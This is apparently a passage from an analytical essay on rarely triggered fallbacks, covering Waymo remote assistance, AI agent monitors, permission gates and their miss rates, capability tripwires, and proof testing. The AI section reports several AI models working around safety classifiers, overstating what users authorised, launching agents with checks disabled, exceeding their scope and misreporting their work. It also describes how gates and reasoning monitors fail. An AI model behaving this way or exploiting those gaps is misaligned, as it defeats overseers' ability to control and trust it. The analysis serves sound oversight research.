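If the first row represents a normal day, 62 of the 70 agents are idle, and a manager might reasonably conclude that the team is too big. Requests can become about five times as frequent without anyone outside the control room noticing. If they then quadruple, to about 20 times the normal rate, more than half the cars are standing still.

The wait also depends on how hard the questions are. If a crowded, dark junction takes an agent 2 minutes to assess instead of 1, the average wait rises from 5.4 minutes to about 16.

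These figures are not an estimate of the waits in San Francisco. Waymo's agents also had to serve other cities, which would lengthen the waits, but its cars resolve many requests without an agent's answer, which would shorten them. The example also ignores that stopped cars block others, which may then need help too.

### Shortening the queue

In the example, any one of four changes would nearly eliminate the wait: 60% fewer requests, about 150 agents instead of 70, half as many cars on the road, or answers that take 25 seconds instead of a minute.

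Waymo chose to reduce requests. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now refining them to suit a larger fleet. Its software update gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out.

This argument is good but incomplete. An unnecessary check is a spurious activation. It does very little harm when most agents are idle, but when all of them are busy, it delays a car that may need help. However, the checks are also a safeguard, and a dark junction in gridlock, perhaps with a police officer directing traffic, is harder to handle than one on a quiet night. Before dropping the checks, Waymo should know how often an agent's answer prevented a mistake. It logs every interaction, so it could find out. When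 Markey asked how often agents' input changes a car's plan, Waymo declined to answer. Alternatively, Waymo could keep the optional checks on normal days and suspend them automatically when the queue gets too long.

Extra staff would help with any kind of surge. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to expand its workforce quickly in an emergency. The blackout took two hours to peak and the worst trouble came in the evening, so trained people on call at home might have arrived in time. They would need regular practice, because Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request. Waymo already has control rooms in four places and can move work between them if one fails, but this doesn't add agents when all four are busy.

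A company can also take cars off the road. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. During the blackout, Waymo delayed doing this because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the power company's estimates of when electricity would return were too optimistic. A company could avoid relying on such forecasts by setting a limit in advance, such as accepting no new trips whenever the average wait for help exceeds 30 seconds.

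Waymo acted earlier when heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026. It had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Even so, several cars got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Reducing the fleet limits how many cars can fail at the same time, but each car still on the road needs a way to recover if it fails.

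Some surges require help that remote agents cannot give. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026. Cars with empty batteries have to be towed or charged, so the response is limited by the number of crews available, and these crews need spare capacity too.

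### Which cars to help first, and what the rest should do

When requests exceed capacity, the order in which agents answer them matters. Smith has seen companies manage this order poorly and suspects that bad queueing can cause longer delays than a shortage of agents alone. If one robotaxi blocks five others, an agent should free that one first, but software that treats every car separately cannot prioritize it this way.

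Triage, or sorting requests by urgency, adds little to the wait for less urgent requests. Suppose that in the example 1 request in 20 comes from a car blocking an emergency vehicle, and these go to the front of the queue. With 70 agents, one becomes free about every second, so the urgent cars wait almost no time, while the average wait for the others rises only from 5.4 minutes to 5.7. It is difficult to know which cars are urgent. A car may not detect an ambulance stuck three vehicles back, even though the dispatcher on hold knows where it is. Waymo told the supervisors that it had since created a triage system.

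Cars still waiting for help need a safe default. Interiano writes that if no agent responds, an Aurora truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can also pull over if they lose contact with their agents. But if the problem in San Francisco was a backlog, as Waymo says, the connection was working and the answers were late, so a fallback that starts only when the connection fails would not have moved those cars. The default should therefore also start when a set time passes without an answer.

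When a junction's traffic lights are out, a car could pull over before the junction or treat it as a four-way stop. Pulling over is usually safer if there is space at the kerb. Crossing may be better if the car is already blocking the junction and its sensors show a clear path. Smith says that a car that just pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4, because it depends on a person to complete the fallback. The companies' assurance that their cars can drive safely without an agent is hard to reconcile with hundreds of cars stopped in the road until an agent responds.

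### A wrong answer in Austin

An agent can also answer promptly and be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

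This account comes from a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport-accident investigator, titled *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). There was no crash. The Waymo car was the first to stop and behaved correctly until the agent replied. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The assurance is more convincing when the car can check the advice itself. If an agent suggests a path through a parked truck, the car's sensors can detect the truck. But if the car requests help because its software is uncertain, it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

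The software can still account for the chance that the agent is wrong. Suppose it puts the probability of active signals at 90%, and agents give the wrong answer 1% of the time. If the agent answers "No", the probability that the signals are active is still about 8%. Driving past children who are boarding a bus could do far more than a dozen times as much harm as waiting needlessly, so the car should stay put. The software could send the question to a second agent, but only when a mistake could be very harmful, since every extra question lengthens the queue. The second agent should not see the first one's answer.

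The agent seems unlikely to have lacked a US driver's licence or seen outdated video, two possibilities Markey's office asks about. The agent was in Michigan, and the office's findings indicate that the Waymo agents without US licences work overseas. The car had also been stopped long enough for four other vehicles to pass the bus, so a video delay of a fraction of a second should not have mattered. A confusing screen or a hasty answer seems more plausible, but the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

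Waymo had said it finished updating its software in November 2025, two months before this incident, to fix the school-bus problem. A year later, the road-safety agency NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the reported violations had happened after the update (Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Better detection might have made the question unnecessary in the January case. But as long as cars send such questions, Waymo also needs to test the people who answer them, including with questions about school buses with active signals.

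### California's rules for remote operators

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University says the blackout showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, through a process that began well before the blackout. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the requirements for remote operators, and the department's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends them to commercial fleets.

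Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, with staff who know the vehicle's situation. When officials declare an area off limits, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. In a blackout, this could keep more cars from entering the area and adding to the queue, but it would not free cars already stuck.

The 30-second rule should be affordable. Even if each of the 31 calls on 20 December had lasted ten minutes, they would have taken only about five hours in total, and a few people with no other duties could probably have handled them. But if the same staff also answer requests from cars, the next surge will again delay both the calls and the requests.

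The section on remote assistants sets no time limit for answering requests from the cars themselves. A company must tell the DMV how it assigns requests and how it decides how many agents should be available. That lets the DMV question a plan based only on average demand, but the section does not require enough staff for a surge. A stronger rule would require companies to show in a drill that their cars stay out of the way when requests far exceed capacity. It would not need to set the number of agents, since a company whose cars pull over safely needs fewer of them.

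The rules on qualifications are also fairly loose. Agents must complete training, be certified for each type of request, and hold a valid driver's licence. The DMV has confirmed that a foreign licence counts, so Waymo can keep using its agents in the Philippines. Markey's office wants remote operators to hold US licences. Knowledge of local traffic law clearly matters, but a licence only indirectly measures whether someone can interpret a scene on a screen, and the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was working in the United States. Testing agents on recorded scenes from the places they serve would measure that skill more directly.

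Companies must now report when a car becomes immobilised, including whether several of their cars stopped at once. But a car counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, so one that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then continues after an agent answers is not included. Under that definition, Waymo might have had to report only the 63 or so retrievals from the blackout, which would have left most of the 1,593 stoppages out of these reports to the DMV.

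## Monitors and tripwires on AI models

A coding agent also stops to ask a person for help, but that person is usually its user, who may get hundreds of these requests while doing other work. Developers therefore also put automated checks around the model. Some block an action, and others pass the work to a weaker model.

### The layers an action passes through

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old copies of the code on her own computer. The agent instead lists the branches on the shared server and prepares a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case from the company's incident log for its coding agent, Claude Code. Several layers of safeguards could stop the command or limit the damage.

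| Layer | What it examines | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier: a model that sorts requests into safe and risky | The request, and any files or web pages the agent reads | Block the request or add a warning |
| Reasoning monitor | The model's written reasoning | Raise an alert |
| Action gate | The command the agent is about to run | Allow it, block it or refer it to a person |
| Permission prompt | The same command, shown to the user | Let the user approve or refuse |
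| Output classifier | The text the model produces | Cut off the answer |
| Later audit | Stored records of earlier work | Limit further harm and improve the other layers |

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the agent's plan before the agent acts, and recommends tamper-evident logs at every stage.

The request in the branch example is ordinary, so the input classifier should let it through. The reasoning monitor may also find nothing wrong, because the agent is trying to help. The action gate is the first layer with a good chance of catching the mistake, followed by the user. An audit could find the mistake only after the branches were deleted.

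Research on control protocols assumes that the primary system may deliberately work against its monitor. In most of the failures below, though, agents misread or exceed their instructions, or users ask for dangerous help.

### A weaker model as the fallback

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it judged the model good enough at hacking and biology to help someone do serious damage. Separate classifiers therefore check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. The fallback policy at launch was conservative: the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered these requests instead, and the user received a notice. A demand on this safeguard is a request for which Fable 5 would otherwise give dangerous help.

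Anthropic set its classifiers cautiously and expected many false alarms. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the classifiers are deliberately set to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes it more likely that a disguised harmful request will still be blocked. Early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions.

Falling back to a weaker model lets a developer keep a wide margin. Suppose a refusal costs a user $10 in lost work, but an answer from Opus costs the user only $1 because it is nearly as good as the primary model's. In the break-even rule, h falls from $10 to $1, so Anthropic can accept ten times as many false alarms for the same total cost. A developer that can only refuse will face more pressure to narrow its classifiers.

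Sending a request to a weaker model prevents harm only if that model cannot do the dangerous task. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. However, it could complete some borderline ones. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls on 12 June. Anthropic suspended the model for all users until 1 July. In tests, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and several other models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it reasonably concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Fable 5. For the same reason, sending those requests to Opus 4.8 would have prevented little harm.

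If a developer upgrades only the primary model, the gap between it and the fallback widens. Each false alarm then means a larger drop in answer quality for the user, which adds pressure to upgrade the fallback too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* now lists the newer Opus 5 as the fallback for biology, but still lists Opus 4.8 for offensive hacking. Upgrading the fallback gives legitimate users better answers, but it can also give dangerous users more help. A developer should therefore repeat its assessment with the new fallback before switching to it, even if the classifiers stay the same.

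Users can turn off automatic switching to the weaker model, but a blocked request then pauses the conversation instead of going through to Fable. This is a good design because users annoyed by the weaker model cannot remove the safeguard by turning off the switching.

### Changing the classifiers after launch

After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

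In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, which had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. To narrow the classifier, staff rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted topics, consulted experts, and retrained it on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

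The finance manager who raised the limit on held payments also got fewer interruptions, but Anthropic, unlike him, checked that the revised safeguard still generally triggered on dangerous requests. However, the announcement doesn't give the old or new classifier's miss rate on those requests. Without those rates, readers can't tell whether the 85% drop came from the classifier getting better at distinguishing harmless questions from dangerous ones, becoming more lenient towards both, or some of each.

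Anthropic also changed its mind about whether users should know when a safeguard was active. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 launched with a hidden limit on its use for AI research, which Anthropic withdrew after a backlash. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while a hidden one could be narrower, ship sooner and cause few false alarms. The company conceded that hiding the limit was "the wrong tradeoff". Hidden safeguards also make false alarms harder to measure, since users who receive a poor answer may blame the model instead.

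### How users come to approve by habit

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. To measure the conditional miss rate, q, Anthropic needed prompts that users should refuse.

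Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Once in each session, a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), so the miss rate, q, was about 86%. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful. Anthropic also used the study to justify a change to its product. But the decline during a session is similar to what vigilance researchers have found elsewhere.

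Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for habituation in real work by following 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

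But the agents may have improved, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. They consider the drop in comments more consistent with habit than with justified trust, partly because reviewers whose approval rates rose also commented less. That pattern is weak evidence of habit, since better code would also leave reviewers with less to comment on.

Experience also changes how people supervise an agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for problems.

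That may be partly right, but users most often interrupted to provide missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Someone who interrupts for these reasons may still miss a dangerous command. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, point out that a pause button is useless unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to press it.

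*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that poor user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. For example, a user who approves a command to run a setup script may be authorising any code inside it.

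### Asking fewer and better questions

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget, so a guard that requests more approvals can make oversight worse. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions in a session, one of them dangerous. If the guard requests approval for every action, and the user catches dangerous actions at the rates in Anthropic's study, the chance of stopping the dangerous one is about 7%. If the guard requests approval for only five actions, with a 90% chance of including the dangerous one, that chance rises to about 15%, which is still poor.

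Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many of those plans over design rather than safety, but the rejections show that people are at least reading them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on one line, the least informative format it describes. A prompt that said "This will permanently delete 14 branches from the shared server" would give a programmer a better chance of noticing a mistake.

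Some systems let a person change the action as well as approve or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon product that can return control to a human operator, who changes the settings or adds context before the action runs. The programmer could then limit the deletion to her own computer.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests adding deliberate pauses, sending alerts when approvals look careless, and rotating people between assisted and unassisted work. However, the dangers remain just as rare with rotation.

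Another possible remedy is a system that learns a user's preferences from past approvals and stops asking about similar actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or time pressure rather than preference. A system trained on such approvals could permanently allow the kinds of actions a user approved carelessly.

### Letting a gate approve instead

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with an action gate. Anthropic began making it the default on several plans in August 2026. In the original design, it has four steps:

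1. Actions on a list of safe operations, such as reading files, run without further checks, as do edits inside the project folder.
2. A fast classifier checks every other action and blocks it if in doubt.
3. If the fast check flags an action, the classifier examines it again with step-by-step reasoning.
4. If the gate still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks the user to step in.

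Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions and misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| Version | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast check, then careful check | 0.4% | 17% |

The careful check removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Under the break-even rule, if 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, this trade is worthwhile only when a missed dangerous action does less than about 7,800 times as much harm as a needless block. A needless block usually leads to just one retry, so deleting a company's main database could easily be more harmful than that limit. But many users would probably switch off a gate that blocked one harmless action in twelve. Anthropic keeps the careful check and advises people to review high-stakes changes to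 live systems themselves.

The gate blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the paid testers did. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the gate would have allowed, so their q as a fallback behind the gate was about 95%. The gate would have blocked 800 of the 910 commands that the testers approved. At least for obvious dangers, a tired person reviewing every command adds very little protection beyond the gate.

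The gate does much worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 scenarios, in which the agent received instructions of varying vagueness for tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting files. The gate missed 115 of 142 risky actions, or 81%. The published rates imply that an earlier rule let 51 of the 115 through before they reached the classifier, so a better classifier would not have caught them.

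Some labels in that test may be wrong, because another Claude model assigned them with only some human checking, and people can disagree about what a vague instruction permits. But Anthropic found the same weakness in its own tests. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The miss rate was 11% for clearly dangerous commands, 17% for real cases of overreach and 81% in the outside test. Because the rate varies so much, a buyer should ask what kinds of danger a quoted miss rate covers.

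Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment, but users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

### When a monitor falls behind the agent

A fixed monitor can fall behind an improving agent, just as a vehicle's safety monitor can fall behind its controller. Permission rules are a simple example. About 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had told it to run programs in languages such as Python without asking. Such a rule might mostly have let an early agent run tests. A more capable agent can write a program that does almost anything, so the same rule now permits far more. Claude Code's auto mode sets these broad rules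 aside because otherwise its classifier would never check some of the most dangerous commands.

Longer tasks also make monitoring harder, because the evidence that a command is dangerous may be in an instruction from half an hour earlier or in a message between two agents. A monitor that checks only the latest command will miss that evidence. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

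Giving a monitor more information can help it catch more attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to test the auto mode classifier. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Across all the attacks, including some that Anthropic had never had access to, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses, neither figure is an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

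More capable agents may also find ways around their checks while trying to finish a task. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that internal monitoring detected the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched other agents with their permission checks turned off. This behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At that rate, 100 million completions could include up to 10,000 cases, plus any that the monitoring missed.

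The same progress can produce better monitors. A stronger model may recognise what an unfamiliar program does when an older monitor cannot. In Yang's tests of action gates, one version of a Claude judge missed far fewer dangerous actions than another. A developer could therefore upgrade the monitor whenever it upgrades the agent. The developer would still have to check that the two do not share too many blind spots, and retest old failures in case the new monitor misses something the old one caught.

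### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A reasoning monitor can use this text to detect a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action. For example, an agent might copy a file to back it up or to send it elsewhere later. The command could be the same in both cases, but the reasoning might show which one the agent intends.

Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if that reasoning is readable and reflects what the model will do. Training could weaken both conditions. If developers reward only correct results and short answers, a model may develop shorthand that a monitor cannot interpret. If they penalise the model whenever the monitor flags its reasoning, it may learn to leave out the flagged part and still take the action. Developers can reduce the second risk by keeping the monitor's flags out of training, but they then give up an easy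 way to discourage bad reasoning.

Auto mode's action gate avoids the problem because it receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, not the agent's reasoning. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations from the gate's input because a persuasive excuse could lead it to approve a dangerous action. In tests, adding those explanations and the results of earlier actions made the gate worse. The gate would therefore work just as well if the agent's reasoning became unreadable, although it cannot detect bad intentions behind a harmless-looking action. Anthropic regards the two layers as complementary, and a developer that loses one should not assume the other can replace it.

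Anthropic blocks requests that try to extract a Fable model's reasoning, so a customer who wants to run a separate monitor depends on whatever version the company provides.

### The cost of monitoring

A processor running a monitor can't be used to serve users. Anthropic says auto mode's classifier uses a small number of extra tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, for each action. Until August 2026, users paid for these tokens, which gave them a reason to turn the classifier off. Anthropic now pays for them on several plans, so users on those plans no longer have that reason, but Anthropic has a reason to make the classifier cheaper.

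Running a fast check on every action, and a careful check only on the actions it flags, saves most of the compute that checking every action carefully would take. Suppose the fast check uses 1 unit of compute per action and the careful one uses 100. If the fast check flags 8.5% of actions, the average is 9.5 units per action. But if the agent starts doing unfamiliar work and the fast check flags 30%, the average rises to 31. A developer short of processors might then set the fast check to flag fewer actions, and users might not notice the extra misses for a long time.

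Using a monitor as strong as the primary adds cost but doesn't necessarily double it, because reading text costs less than writing it. At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million tokens written. At those prices, having a second copy read everything the first wrote would add 20% to the cost of the writing, plus the cost of anything the second copy wrote. Having it read a tenth of the work would reduce the 20% to 2%, but it would miss most failures that happen only once.

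Sampling is better suited to later audits, which look for patterns. Anthropic keeps records of all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests that look harmless individually. An audit might reveal that agents delete the wrong branches every week, although it cannot restore those branches.

### What makes a capability threshold binding

The rule that returns control to a user after three blocked actions in a row is a tripwire. If the gate wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and these errors are independent, it will block all three by chance about once in 16 million sequences of three harmless actions. False alarms are probably more common in practice, because an agent may retry nearly the same action and be blocked again. The software enforces the rule automatically, so nobody has to decide whether a session deserves an exception.

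AI developers also use tripwires for whole models. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the framework commits the developer to a response, such as stronger safeguards, restricted access or no release.

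A capability threshold must be set below the level at which a model becomes dangerous, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 on some test, scores double every four months, and the necessary safeguards take six months to build. The developer must start work when a model scores about 35. A threshold of 80 would leave less than six weeks to build them.

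Restricting access to a model can give its developer time to finish the safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the first model of Fable 5's class only to selected organisations that defend important software. It doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before it released Fable 5 to the public in June with the new classifiers.

A threshold on a whole model is less binding than one built into software, because people have to carry out the response, often when a delay would cost their company money. They will find it harder to make excuses if the framework specifies the test, the score and the response before anyone knows the results. A developer can still rewrite its framework, but others can see the change if the commitment was public.

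Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, the techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, shows how a tripwire can trigger too late. The scale would score each jailbreak on the ability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, so the tripwire could only limit the harm. The proposal would be stronger with a deadline for confirming the severity and an automatic response in the meantime, such as sending all cybersecurity requests to the weaker model.

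### OpenAI's shelved release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests, which measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. According to OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, the model did worse than its predecessor on two of these tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

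Exceeding authority and hiding it from the user are faults that make each other worse. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority on 1 task in 1,000 and hides this 10% of the time. The user then misses 1 violation in every 10,000 tasks. If a new model exceeds its authority twice as often and hides it 30% of the time, the user misses 6 in every 10,000. Exceeding authority more often raises the primary failure rate, p, and hiding it more often raises q, because a user who relies on the agent's report is less likely to catch the failure.

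Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was probably expensive. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. But the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so customers could keep using a strong model. Having a good older model available makes it easier to hold back a new one, just as Opus makes it easier to block a request to Fable.

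The reported comparison with a predecessor is a useful warning sign but would be a weak tripwire by itself. If a developer lets each model be up to 10% worse than the last, the failure rate could be 2.6 times as high after ten releases. Even a rule that no model may be worse than its predecessor would let total harm grow if each new model did more work with less supervision. A fixed limit on serious violations would prevent the gradual rise in the failure rate, and lowering that limit as the model takes on more work would address the growth in total harm.

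*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for scrapping the model, apparently unilaterally, but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether to release a potentially dangerous model. OpenAI acted on a bad test result at some cost to itself, which is evidence that its internal tests influence releases. But if the same company runs the tests, sets the standard and decides what to do when a model falls short, its managers can stop applying the standard whenever they want.

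## Testing a fallback that is rarely needed

An operator can check whether a rarely triggered monitor or tripwire still works by waiting for real failures and counting the misses, or by deliberately creating situations that should trigger it. Waiting takes no effort at first but is usually far too slow.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a fallback has met n demands and missed none. If it misses each demand with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of such a record is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that would give this record only a 5% chance. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3,

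upper bound on q ≈ 3 ÷ n

Sixty demands without a failure therefore show only that q is probably below 5%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 such demands, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000.

A household with a 3% chance of fire each year would need about 2,000 years to collect 60 demands on its smoke alarm. Ahrens could estimate q by combining the fires of a whole country, but a family can't learn from a national average that its own battery is dead. Combining data from many years has a similar weakness. If a fleet's safe-stop software worked on 60 demands over five years and engineers rewrote it last month, most of that record comes from the old version.

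### How often to look for hidden faults

Process engineers don't wait for demands. They run proof tests, which are deliberate tests for hidden faults in a safeguard that normally stands idle. Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per year, and each one disables the fallback until the next test finds it. If tests are T years apart, the chance that the fallback is broken starts at zero after each test and rises to about λ × T just before the next. A demand can come at any time, so on average

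q ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, derives this formula for the probability of failure on demand (PFD). If λ is 0.02 a year, yearly tests keep q at 0.01, while tests every ten years let it rise to about 0.1. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, uses the same formula, but only for safeguards that face at most one demand a year and at most two per test interval. The formula also covers only faults that arise in service. If a fallback was never able to handle some failures, it will miss them however often it is tested.

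Most proof tests find nothing, but they limit how long a fault can stay hidden. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, a component develops two hidden faults per million hours, or about 0.0175 a year, so about 56 yearly tests pass before a fault appears. If nobody tested the component for those 56 years, q would average more than a third. A plant with 25 such components would find a fault roughly every second year, but a manager with just one could see decades of clean tests and decide that they are a waste of money.

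The simple formula assumes a perfect test. According to Rausand and Lundteigen in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, this means that the test must match the conditions of a real demand and reveal every hidden fault without causing new ones, and that repairs must leave the equipment as good as new. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, write that assuming tests reveal every fault is overly optimistic for many applications, since deliberately upsetting a process is often impractical or dangerous.

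If tests can find only a share C of the faults, the rest stay hidden until someone replaces or fully overhauls the fallback after L years. The average is then

q ≈ C × λ × T ÷ 2 + (1 − C) × λ × L ÷ 2

The table uses λ = 0.02 and a fallback that stays in service for 20 years.

| Test plan | q from faults the tests can find | q from faults they cannot find | Total q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, finding 80% of faults | 0.008 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
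| Monthly, finding 80% | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| Yearly, finding 80%, with a full overhaul after 10 years | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Yearly, finding 95% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

In the first row, five-sixths of q comes from the 20% of faults that the tests never cover, so testing twelve times as often barely helps. An operator with money for improvements should usually spend it on a more thorough test.

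However, thorough tests can be disruptive. To test a shutdown valve fully, a plant may have to stop production, and both the shutdown and the restart add some risk. Operators can instead move the valve about 15% of the way and back, which shows that it isn't stuck but not that it closes tightly. Rausand and Lundteigen describe two reasons for adding these partial tests. A company can keep its full tests on schedule, which lowers q, or run fewer of them, which saves money and leaves q unchanged. Because the company could truthfully report testing more often in either case, such a report doesn't show that q has fallen.

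### Planted threats in airport luggage

When the fallback is a person, the tester has to create test cases that look real. Many airports do this with threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was artificial. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image.

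In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million images of threats that software had planted in 2.9% of the bags seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. To test whether screeners who caught more planted images also caught more real threats, the researchers compared these hit rates with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners caught 79% of these items on average. When a screener's hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher, the odds of catching a real item were 48% higher, enough to raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Earlier research had found only a modest correlation in one data set and none in another.

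Measuring one screener's performance reliably takes many images. When the average hit rate was below 90%, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. That is good enough for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a low score has consequences for the screener. As hit rates rose, the scores bunched together near the top and became less informative. In the last half-year, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 images per screener, more than any screener saw.

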